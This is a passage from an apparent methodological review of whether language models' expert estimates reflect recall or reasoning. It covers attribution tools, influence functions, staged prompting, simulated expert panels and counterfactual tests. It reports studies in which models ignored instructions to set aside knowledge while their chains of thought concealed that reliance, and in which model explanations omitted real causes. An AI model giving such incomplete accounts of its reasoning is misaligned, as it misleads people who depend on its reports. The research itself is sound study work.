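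Whether the model's account is true probably also depends on whether it can recall a stock explanation. Training text contains many explanations of how to add numbers and why a scientist might not make a list, but none of the random weight that an imaginary Macbeth gives to ceiling height. No study here varied only whether a stock explanation was available.

The two groups of studies also set different standards. One treats a correlation of 0.5 as success because it beats chance, while in the other a disclosure rate of 50 per cent looks like failure because it misses half of the cases. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing instead whether a model's decision and its report share an internal computation, without judging the report's content.

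Asking a model where its expert judgement came from more closely resembles the cases with negative results. The question concerns the cause of one answer, and the field's literature offers many respectable reasons that the model could cite whether or not they produced that answer.

### Matching an answer to training text

People with access to a model's training text can search it for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, built at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. The data for OLMo 2 32B contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the data and cannot be extended without losing the match. It keeps the matches with the rarest combinations of words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the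 documents by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of about 450 tokens.

In one example, OLMo wrote that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in OLMo's training data. In another, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and one line of its calculation, ending in 210, also appeared in the data.

The calculation shows why a match does not prove copying. There are 210 ways to choose four items from ten, and anyone who writes the step in standard notation will produce much the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the output. A match on a long, unusual sentence about UK mortality would be stronger evidence of copying than a match on "2.3 per cent", which must occur in many unrelated documents.

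Finding no match is weak evidence of reasoning, because OLMoTrace misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how easily this happens with computer code. Renaming variables broke up the matching stretches, and on extracts longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method at ranking the true source. A model that rewords "avoided deaths" as "lower mortality" would probably cause the same problem.

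### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a document had counted for more or less in training. The exact test would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. The usual approximation is

influence ≈ ∇*L*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(document).

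Here *L* is the training penalty for a piece of text, and its gradient ∇*L* shows how a small change in each parameter affects that penalty. *H* describes how sharply the average penalty curves around the trained model. The influence is high when the parameter changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's replies to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

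For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers. The most influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. The finding that models draw on procedures more than on stated answers when they reason comes from this study.

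In the air-pollution case, training documents that influenced the answer would similarly suggest reasoning if they explain how to apply a relative risk to a change in concentration, and recall if they include a report that states the 2.3 per cent. But Ruis and colleagues tested only simple mathematics, which has fixed procedures that most expert judgements lack. They also used a small sample of the training text, so they could have missed important documents.

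Influence estimates can be wrong about individual documents too. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. High-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats such methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

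This weakens the inference that the model reasoned when the method finds no document stating the answer, since the method may have missed one. The contrast that Ruis and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, because they used the same method for both kinds of question. They also removed influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

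### Reading recall from internal activity

A third check uses only the model's parameters. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave questions to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the internal activity at the last token of each question. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, or vector. They averaged the vectors for questions that needed reasoning and subtracted the average for those that needed memory. The difference is a direction, and a new question's position along it gives a score.

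In Llama 3 8B, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question required. Hong and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along the direction while they answered. On the reasoning questions from one benchmark, Gemma 2 9B went from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent correct, though many other gains were only a point or two. Pushing the other way hurt performance less on a well-known set of school maths problems than on versions with new numbers. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the originals.

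For expert judgements, the main weakness is that the score comes from the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It may therefore reflect the kind of question rather than how the model will answer it. The air-pollution question looks like a calculation, so it could score as reasoning even if the model had memorised the result.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a direction in the activations of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones with 99.75 per cent accuracy. But a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 96 per cent. Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The directions in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A newly calculated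 direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, so the distinction survived but its location changed. Although this was a single, very small model, anyone who uses such a direction should recalculate it for each version of a model.

### What a chat user can check

Someone with only a chat window cannot run any of these internal checks on a closed model but can test whether an explanation is valid, which Nwadike and colleagues distinguish from whether it is faithful. If the inputs and arithmetic are correct, the 2.3 per cent is well supported, even if the model recalled it and supplied the steps afterwards. This test works less well for a question such as how much of the harm is due to the particles themselves, because equally defensible steps could lead to several different answers.

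She should give little weight to a model's failure to mention recall. Suppose that she considers recall and reasoning equally likely, that a model which recalled its answer says so 25 per cent of the time, and that a model which reasoned never claims to have recalled. If the model says nothing about recall, the probability that it recalled the answer is

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43,

barely below the original 50 per cent. With a disclosure rate of 70 per cent, it would fall to 23 per cent. An admission is more informative, though the hint experiments did not measure how often models admit to influences that played no part.

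If the interface shows the chain of thought, that is worth reading along with the answer, since acknowledgements are more common there. The analyst can also put the same question to an OLMo model in the Allen Institute's public playground and run OLMoTrace on the reply. This cannot show what ChatGPT or Claude learned from, but if OLMo gives the same figure and OLMoTrace finds it in a report, she has a published source that the other models may also have seen.

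## Asking for the judgement in stages

When a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation often leaves out the real cause, so an analyst may prefer to record the model's working at each stage. In staged prompting, she asks for a judgement through separate requests in a fixed order and saves each reply before sending the next. The method draws on SHELF and Delphi, which record human experts' views at each step. The saved replies give her more to check than a single number, but they do not prove that the model derived the number from them.

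### Seven requests

This sequence suits most quantities, including the fall in UK mortality from cleaner air. All seven requests go into one conversation.

1. "Restate the quantity, with its population, starting point, time period and units. Note any other reading of the question that would change the answer. Do not estimate anything yet."
2. "List what would make the quantity larger or smaller, and say roughly how much each factor matters."
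3. "List the figures you would use. Label each one as given, recalled or assumed. Name the source of each recalled figure, or write 'source unknown'. Leave out published estimates of the quantity itself."
4. "Calculate an estimate from the figures on your list. Show each step, and mark any number that was not on the list."
5. "Give a low and a high value for each figure and recalculate. Then give a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising."
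6. "What estimates of this quantity have other people published? Explain any difference between theirs and yours."
7. "Keep your estimate or revise it. If you revise it, name the fact or step that justifies the change."

The first reply shows which question the model is answering. Mortality falls by about 0.7 per cent in the first year and 2.3 per cent after twenty years, so a model that never mentions the period could be estimating either effect.

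A model can easily recall a list of factors from a textbook, so the list alone is little evidence of reasoning. It becomes useful when the analyst compares it with the calculation. If the model lists nitrogen dioxide as a reason for a lower figure but leaves it out of the calculation, she has found a gap between the two.

The third and fourth replies let her redo the calculation. With 8, 5 and 1.08, the correct formula gives 2.3 per cent, while a model that takes three-tenths of 8 per cent gets 2.4. A figure that does not follow from the list must have come from somewhere else. The labels are still self-reports, so a figure marked "assumed" may be one the model has read many times.

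This sequence starts with the estimate, unlike SHELF, which collects the bounds first, because the range comes from varying the estimate's inputs. Using COMEAP's interval for the relative risk gives a range of 1.7 to 2.6 per cent. A model that accounts for nitrogen dioxide should extend the range lower, since adjusting for it could leave a fall of only 0.6 per cent.

The last two replies show how much published answers influence the estimate. Suppose the model moves from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent after naming a report that gives 2.3. The revision is sound if the reason given is that the first estimate used COMEAP's old coefficient. If the only reason is that the report gives that figure, the final estimate is the report's, but the analyst still has the earlier one.

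A model with extended reasoning can recall or work out the final answer before it writes its first reply, so the order of its replies may differ from the order in which it formed the answer.

### Ten models and an evidence dossier

A test published in September 2025 used a similar procedure. A specialist in expert elicitation gave ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the questions that human experts answer in SHELF. One task was to judge the length of the largest living giant squid, and the other was the question about cleaner air and UK mortality. Each model answered each question five times and was told to use only the dossier provided, not its training.

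Every model gave a coherent first judgement with reasons. For the squid, the models' final medians ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. But when prompted to check and revise their answers, about half of the models sometimes changed their numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. On the air-quality question, most models adjusted the gap between their quartiles, typically by up to 3 percentage points, which is a lot if the answer is near 2.3 per cent.

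The specialist called the coherent first judgements a dramatic improvement on late 2024, but gave no results from that time to compare them with. The claim is consistent with the psychology priors that models produced in 2024, which hardly changed from one branch of psychology to another. But those models had no dossier, so some of the improvement could come from supplying one.

Telling a model to use only the dossier does not prove that it did. The squid dossier comes with SHELF as an example, so the models may have been trained on it. The best evidence on such instructions comes from forecasting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some questions had resolved before the models' training cutoffs and some after. If the instruction worked, the models should have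 done equally well on both groups.

The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap overall, ranging from 33 per cent on politics questions to 91 per cent on business questions. Heavily reported events may be harder to set aside, and the same may be true of famous findings.

The questions after the cutoff may have been harder, which could explain some of this, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most or all of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. This is good evidence of leaked knowledge, though it covers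 only one pair of models.

The models trained for extended reasoning had a larger gap than the others, even though 98.8 per cent of their chains of thought contained no reference to later events. Similarly, a model could use a remembered figure while citing only the dossier. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues supplied no evidence with their questions, whereas a good dossier gives a model something to reason from.

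### A panel of simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz ran the fullest trial of staged elicitation, a Delphi study with models in every role. For the cybersecurity questions, they gave five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. Each copy read the same evidence and gave an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another copy acted as mediator and summarised the spread of estimates and the main arguments, without attributing them or recommending a value. The panellists then confirmed or revised their estimates, and the final answer was the mean or median.

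To measure accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate at a time on three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

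The correlations with the true rates were between 0.91 and 0.98. The correlation for BountyBench is inflated because patching a flaw is far easier for these agents than detecting one, so predicting the average for each type of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. The panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

All these results come from a single round, before any mediation. They show that the panels could estimate success rates well, but not that the later stages of the Delphi procedure helped.

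Three comparisons with human panels used the full procedure. In one, experts judged how likely an attacker was to build working malware with help from models of different abilities. Two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from the first panel's by 5.0 and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. In the second, on ransomware, the models were close to the humans on probabilities but not on counts. Humans and models estimated how many groups would be active if attackers had the most capable AI, starting from a baseline of 10. The median estimate was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

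The third comparison repeated a 2019 study of melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 millimetres to sea level, roughly half the human median of 120. The study was published before the models' cutoffs, so they could have learned its results. Their estimates suggest that they did not simply repeat those results, though they may have recalled lower figures from other work.

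### When the panel misread the question

The briefing for one ransomware question said that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The humans read the question as asking about the $550,000. In each model's panel, four of the five panellists instead started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear that it covered only victims who pay, every panellist started within 6 per cent of $550,000. Asking the panellists to restate the quantity might have exposed the problem before any of them gave an estimate.

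The revision round made matters worse for Opus 4.1. Its one panellist with the intended reading had estimated $575,000, but dropped to $275,000 after the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the others. It explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing up two quantities. Requiring a reason for every revision would not have prevented Opus 4.1's revision, but it lets the analyst see that the panellist moved because of the panel's average and not because of a fact about ransoms.

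Agreement after discussion is a poor sign of accuracy. Personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round of the ransomware study and by 0.5 after mediation. The same persona on two models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 after mediation. Replacing the experts with five identical "superforecasters" in the malware study changed the panels' estimates by 3 points or less.

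Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found the same pattern on questions whose answers they could check. They gave 15 open-weight models Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. About 91 per cent of the variation in a model's errors came from mistakes that all its answers to a question shared. If ρ is that proportion, then *N* answers from one model are worth

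*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30 answers and a ρ of 0.906, this comes to 1.1.

When models in teams of five revised their answers over two rounds after seeing one another's, their disagreement fell by 93 per cent but their shared error barely changed. Models that revised alone, seeing only their own previous answer, improved at least as much. These were small models without extended reasoning, so newer ones may make better use of the discussion. The first-round estimates are still worth recording, because the final spread will make the panel look more certain than is justified.

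### Recall in the panel's estimates

Most of the panels' accuracy on the benchmarks disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI agents. They ran two more tests to check whether the panels had memorised the scores. Both used Cybench, the only one of the three benchmarks whose early results predate the models' cutoffs.

In the first check, they asked for each agent's success rate without showing any other scores or descriptions. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 for the full panels. In the second, they looked only at agents whose results came out after each model's cutoff. The errors were slightly higher than for the full panels, at 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Opus 4.1, but with only 11 and 8 agents the differences could be due to chance.

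Memorised scores therefore can't explain most of the accuracy. The names did carry some information for Opus 4.1, whose unaided error was 13.4, well below the error of 20.0 from using the average of the other agents' true scores as the estimate. GPT-5.1 hardly did better than that average.

The panellists' written reasons suggest how the names helped. One panellist ranked GPT-4o below Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had scored 60 per cent, and above o3-mini, which had scored 22.5 per cent, and estimated about 30 per cent. If its written reasons are faithful, the panellist reasoned its way to this estimate by combining a ranking it remembered with the two scores in the prompt.

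The prompt itself may also have contributed to the gain. A model cannot remember the abilities of a system released after its own training, so for the newest agents the panels must have relied on version numbers, the descriptions in the prompt or both. Some of those descriptions contain hints about the results. The one for Claude 4 Opus on Cybench says "Higher success rate suggests substantially improved autonomous cybersecurity reasoning". If the panel was given this sentence while estimating that agent's score, it was reading about the result in the prompt rather than recalling it or reasoning towards it. The hints cannot explain the whole gain, because most of it appeared when the agents' identities were revealed and the benchmark was still anonymous. It is unclear how much of the effect of revealing those identities came from the names alone and how much came from the descriptions.

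### Asking for reflection, ranges and several estimates

Other researchers have put several stages into a single prompt. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked three models for prior distributions on what predicts heart disease and what makes concrete strong. They told each model to say how it would use its knowledge, "simulating the consultation of relevant literature". The model then had to propose a moderately informative set of priors and a vaguer one, justify every number, compare the sets and divide its confidence between them.

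The models got the direction of the effects right. For heart disease, they also converted what they recalled into the log-odds that the statistical model needed, which takes some reasoning. They were less good at judging their own work. Riegler and colleagues scored each set by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data, which is large when a prior gives little probability to values the data support. Lower scores are better:

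| Model | Heart disease (moderate / vague) | Concrete (moderate / vague) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 / 1.07 | 1.67 / 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 / 1.55 | 1.09 / 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 / 4.19 | 22.50 / 3.73 |

For heart disease, all three models put 60 or 65 per cent of their confidence in the moderate set, although it was the worse set for two of them. In their vague sets for heart disease, ChatGPT and Gemini centred every effect on zero, a default that did not reflect the knowledge in their preceding output.

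Riegler and colleagues say their structured prompt gives more reliable suggestions than a simple request, but they did not test a simple request for comparison. They also wonder whether the simulated literature review led the models to recall strong textbook associations without allowing for the particular dataset. That seems plausible, since the models cited famous projects such as the Framingham Heart Study. The problem may also lie partly in the data, because 46 per cent of the people in the heart dataset had the disease, far more than in the general population.

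Letting a model reason for longer does not fix its ranges either. Hobor and colleagues found that their models' 95 per cent intervals contained the truth at most 44 per cent of the time. Higher reasoning effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates, but they did not contain the truth significantly more often.

They had more success with a correction after the fact, called conformal prediction. It needs questions with known answers, like the seed questions in Cooke's method. For each one, the analyst divides the model's error by the width of its interval. She then finds the value *q* that about 95 per cent of these ratios do not exceed, and replaces each new interval with

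estimate ± *q* × (upper bound − lower bound).

Typical values of *q* were between 2 and 5. With a *q* of 2, an interval of 2.1 to 2.5 per cent around an estimate of 2.3 becomes 1.5 to 3.1. Under Hobor and colleagues' formula, these values of *q* make the intervals four to ten times as wide, although they describe the widening as two to five times. They recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject. The correction can fail if the new question is unlike the ones with known answers, which is a real danger with quantities that nobody has measured.

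Another way to elicit uncertainty is to ask for several weighted estimates at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a version of this to draw out less typical answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested it on judgement problems that often mislead people. In one, the model estimated the probability that a keen hiker and birdwatcher both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 per cent when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave values from 0.5 to 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent.

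Across models, the format had no consistent benefit. It made Qwen3-8B much less sensitive to irrelevant numbers and gpt-oss-120b more sensitive. Only one of Jhang's 45 preregistered tests found an effect clearly larger than the preset threshold, and that effect was harmful. When models were told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, the format moved gpt-oss-120b's answers almost 11 points further from the correct answer of 100 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer.

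A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. Asking for weights made the estimates themselves worse, raising the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Once a model had given the weights, using them instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points. An analyst who wants a spread of opinion may do better to ask for unweighted estimates, or to repeat the question in new conversations.

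### Published answers first or last

The seven requests leave published estimates until last, but there is a reasonable case for putting them first. Someone who starts from the literature has better inputs and is less likely to overlook something basic. On prediction-market questions, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the crowd's current estimate as the most powerful single input. *AlphaBet* (2026) tells its forecasting agents to begin with the usual outcome in similar cases before looking at the details.

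A model that can look up existing estimates may not give an independent judgement. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model that finds the market's probabilities can just copy them, which makes a comparison with the market meaningless. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) keeps market prices out of the prompt and blocks the most popular prediction-market sites. Blocking access is safer than telling a model to ignore what it finds, but it doesn't remove figures already stored in the model's parameters.

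Web search can also make estimates worse, as it did overall in a preliminary experiment by Hobor and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77 per cent, while GPT-5.2 may have improved. The exact statistics in these questions do not appear in published sources, so a search would mostly turn up figures for similar quantities. The models' estimates may have moved towards those figures, but the researchers did not check this.

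A sensible compromise is to collect inputs early and conclusions late, so the third request leaves out published estimates of the quantity itself. Inputs and conclusions aren't always easy to distinguish, because a coefficient of 1.08 is an input to the question about UK mortality but the answer to a question about the strength of the effect.

None of the studies described here tested this seven-step order against another order or a direct prompt. The nearest evidence is a pilot by Jhang on short probability stories. When GPT-4o mini gave five estimates in any order, its average error was 19.3 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for a direct answer. When it committed to one estimate before giving the five in ascending order, the error fell to 7.3. Committing early may therefore help, but the model is old and the pilot had only four problems per condition. For an important question, an analyst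 can run both orders in separate conversations. Any difference between the final figures is a rough measure of how much the literature influenced the answer.

### Where the stages help

Staging improves the answer most clearly when the steps are known and the prompt supplies the inputs. In the same pilot, asking GPT-4o mini to write down its starting probability, the effect of the evidence and the result cut its error from 10.9 to 6.4 points. The UK mortality question meets both conditions once the analyst has chosen the coefficient and the starting level.

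When the model has to choose the inputs itself, breaking up the problem can make the answer worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list factors for a Fermi problem and let a program multiply them. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent, and adding a fixed list of reference values made the errors larger still. The errors had not come from arithmetic, and several bad guesses multiplied together can be further from the truth than one. Judging how much of the harm from dirty air is due to the particles themselves looks more like this case, because no standard list of factors exists.

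Sometimes asking in stages doesn't change the estimate and only makes it easier to inspect, and even then the written reasons may omit what matters. In the ransom example, one GPT-5.1 panellist's written reasons contained the multiplication that led to $165,000. None of Opus 4.1's written reasons did, and the multiplication appeared only in the reasoning traces. On the number of ransomware groups, both models gave the same limits in their final reasons, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but their estimates differed by a factor of 6.5. Across the whole ransomware study, 11 types of argument explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained. The reasons describe the considerations well but rarely show how the model turned them into an estimate.

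The worst case is a model that recalls the published conclusion and uses the stages to arrive at it. For example, it recalls 2.3 per cent, lists a starting level of 8 and a coefficient of 1.08, and calculates 2.3. Every step is correct, and the record looks the same as one from a model that has never seen the result. Staging is most likely to mislead here, because seven tidy replies are more persuasive than one number.

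This is easier to catch when the listed inputs don't produce the recalled answer. A model that recalls 2.3 per cent but lists the 2024 starting level of 7.2 can reach 2.3 only by getting the calculation wrong, since those inputs give 1.7. The analyst can check for this by copying the list of inputs into a new conversation, without the original question, and asking only for the calculation. To see whether the model chose its inputs to fit the recalled answer, she can collect the list in several new conversations and settle the values herself before anyone does the calculation.

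## Changing the question to see whether the answer moves

A model that has memorised a number can still write a series of orderly replies leading up to it, so the changed-question test does not rely on those replies. The analyst alters the question, asks it in a new conversation and compares the two final answers. A reasoned answer should change when a decisive fact changes, but not when only the wording changes.

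### What should move and what should stay

Suppose the UK's air started at 11 µg/m³ of fine particles instead of 8. Reaching the WHO guideline of 5 would then mean a fall of six micrograms rather than three, and mortality would drop by

1 − 1.08^(−0.6) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 per cent.

A model that answers 2.3 per cent for a start of 8 and 4.5 per cent for a start of 11 has followed the facts. If it answers 2.3 both times, it is probably repeating a figure. A set of edits is more informative than a single one:

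| Edit to the question | Reasoned answer | Repeated figure |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same facts | 2.3% | 2.3%, unless the new words no longer prompt it |
| Start at 11, target of 5 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Start at 11, target of 8 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Start at 5, target of 5 | 0% | 2.3% |
| UK population of 90 million | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| "UK" and "WHO" removed, numbers kept | 2.3% | Often another figure |

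The edit with a target of 8 detects a model that raises its answer whenever the starting level is higher. Under the log-linear assumption, only the difference between the two levels matters, so any fall of three micrograms gives 2.3 per cent. The population edit adds a fact that doesn't affect a percentage. A default answer would appear as the same figure in most rows, but it would also remain after the names were removed.

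The analyst should compare the model's new answer with its own first answer. If the model uses COMEAP's old coefficient of 1.06, its answer should rise from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent when the question changes. A model that gives this result has still reasoned, although from an outdated input. The analyst also needs to run each version several times, because a move from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent may be due to chance.

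### Counterfactual tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gave the test its present form and called the altered problems counterfactual tasks. It describes a task as a function *f*_w(*x*), whose answer depends on an input *x* and a set of background conditions *w*, called a world. Most text assumes a default world, in which people count in base ten and Python numbers the items in a list from zero. A counterfactual task changes *w* but can be solved by the same method.

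In base ten, for example, 36 + 57 is 93. In base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and a carry is worth nine, the same sum is 104. A model with a general method for addition should get both right, while a model that has mostly memorised sums in base ten should get the second wrong.

Wu and colleagues built eleven such tasks. They invented a version of Python that counts from one, swapped the knights and bishops in chess openings, and rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The researchers concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

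Those models are more than three years old, so the size of their drop is a poor guide to current ones, but later models show the same pattern. In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven later models, including DeepSeek-R1, to predict the output of computer code. All seven scored lower after the researchers rewrote the inputs and outputs without changing the logic.

### Removing the names

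An analyst testing a model's expert judgements can remove the names, swap the descriptions, alter a decisive fact, or pose a problem whose answer can be derived but appears in no text. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) ran nearly all of these kinds of test on one kind of judgement, the prior distribution for a regression coefficient.

A regression predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, from several features. Each coefficient is the change in the outcome when one feature rises by a standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Twenty houses are too few to estimate eight coefficients well, so a good prior can improve the predictions. Zou and Liu told the models that they were expert statisticians and would not see the data. For each coefficient, the models gave a mean, a standard deviation and one sentence of reasoning.

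The main results come from two models. Claude Opus 4.7 answered three times for each of five datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, answered for those five and for everything else, including all the later tests. Most of the conclusions therefore concern this smaller model and one style of prompt.

The researchers replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and described each feature only as a standardised number. Both models then fell back on default values. Claude Opus 4.7 gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every run. Gemini gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems, with standard deviations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

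Zou and Liu next told Gemini not to answer zero, to check whether its earlier answers had hidden any knowledge. The signs it gave followed a pattern set by the order of the list. The first coefficient was positive every time, the second was negative in 94 per cent of the answers, the third was positive in 95 per cent and the fourth was negative in 83 per cent. Across the problems, the signs were right 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. On a few datasets the pattern resembled real knowledge, because the first column happened to have a strong positive effect.

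These results show that everything useful in the models' answers came from the names and descriptions, but not whether the models remembered the effects or worked them out. Zou and Liu warn that anonymising cannot separate understanding from recall. A model needs the word "income" whether it is recalling a published coefficient for income and house prices or reasoning about what buyers can afford. Without that word, a sensible statistician would also choose a mean of zero.

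Removing the names can also fail to hide the subject. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports that commercial models given company news with the names masked picked the right company from four candidates in 62 to 74 per cent of cases, against 28 per cent for a guess made without reading the news. A drug approval or a store count can be enough to identify a firm. Likewise, a question about "a country whose advisory committee recommends 1.08" still points to the UK. The analyst can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which country it thinks the question describes.

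### Swapping the descriptions

A swap keeps all the words in the prompt but attaches them to different things. Zou and Liu took data on New York house sales, gave the columns neutral names and moved every description to the wrong column. They then correlated Gemini's new means with its original ones, matching them once by description and once by column. In a small pilot the correlations were 0.96 by description and 0.14 by column, but the planned significance test was inconclusive.

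The larger experiment used 20 new rearrangements, and Gemini followed the descriptions in all 20. If it had ignored them, the chance of that result would have been about one in a million. In further runs, the researchers moved only some of the descriptions, and the link between the answers and the original columns weakened as they moved more. The model was therefore responding to what each description meant rather than its place in the list. The researchers call this dependence on descriptions, not reasoning, because a model could simply recall an effect for each description in turn.

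The result changed when the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions moved. On 17 of the 28 problems, Gemini's answers stayed almost the same as before the swap, with a median correlation of at least 0.90. The contrast is clearest in the New York data, where Gemini followed the moved descriptions in none of the rearrangements when the real column names were in place. But it followed them in most rearrangements of a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, where the columns are called only X1 to X8. On that dataset, the misplaced priors made predictions up to 53 per cent worse than those from a vague prior centred on zero.

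When a model trusts a familiar name over the description that comes with it, it may be recalling the literature, or it may be reasoning that the description is wrong. If a column called "income" came with the description "age of the building", a careful statistician might also trust the name and suspect a labelling mistake. An analyst can reduce this ambiguity by telling the model which is correct. In the air-pollution case, she could keep the name PM2.5 but tell the model to use a relative risk of 1.02 per 10 µg/m³. The answer should fall to 0.6 per cent, and a model that still answers 2.3 per cent has relied on the name instead of the stated risk.

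### Altering a decisive fact

The edit from 8 to 11 is an example of the third version, and the best controlled experiments on it use school mathematics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, combined this kind of edit with paraphrasing. They took problems in 11 languages that a model could solve without writing any reasoning, because it is most likely to have memorised those. They then either changed a single number so that the old answer became wrong, or reworded and reordered the text but kept every number.

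The models were three versions of DeepSeek-R1 that its developers had distilled into smaller networks. These are the results in English:

| Parameters | Gave the old answer after a number changed (no written reasoning / with reasoning) | Right after a paraphrase (no written reasoning / with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% / 16% | 86% / 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |

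Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but worked most of them out afresh. The share of old answers is an upper limit on memorisation, because about 10 per cent of the edits left the answer unchanged. The scores also cover ten attempts at each problem, so a single repeat of the old answer may have been enough to count. Even so, written reasoning reduced the repeats at every model size, which is a good argument for letting a model reason before it gives an estimate.

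The paraphrase results are weaker evidence of reasoning than the researchers suggest. They count against word-for-word recall, but a model could pass the paraphrase test without reasoning if it recalled the conclusion in a form that survives rewording. The evidence is persuasive only when the answer changes with the number and stays the same under paraphrase.

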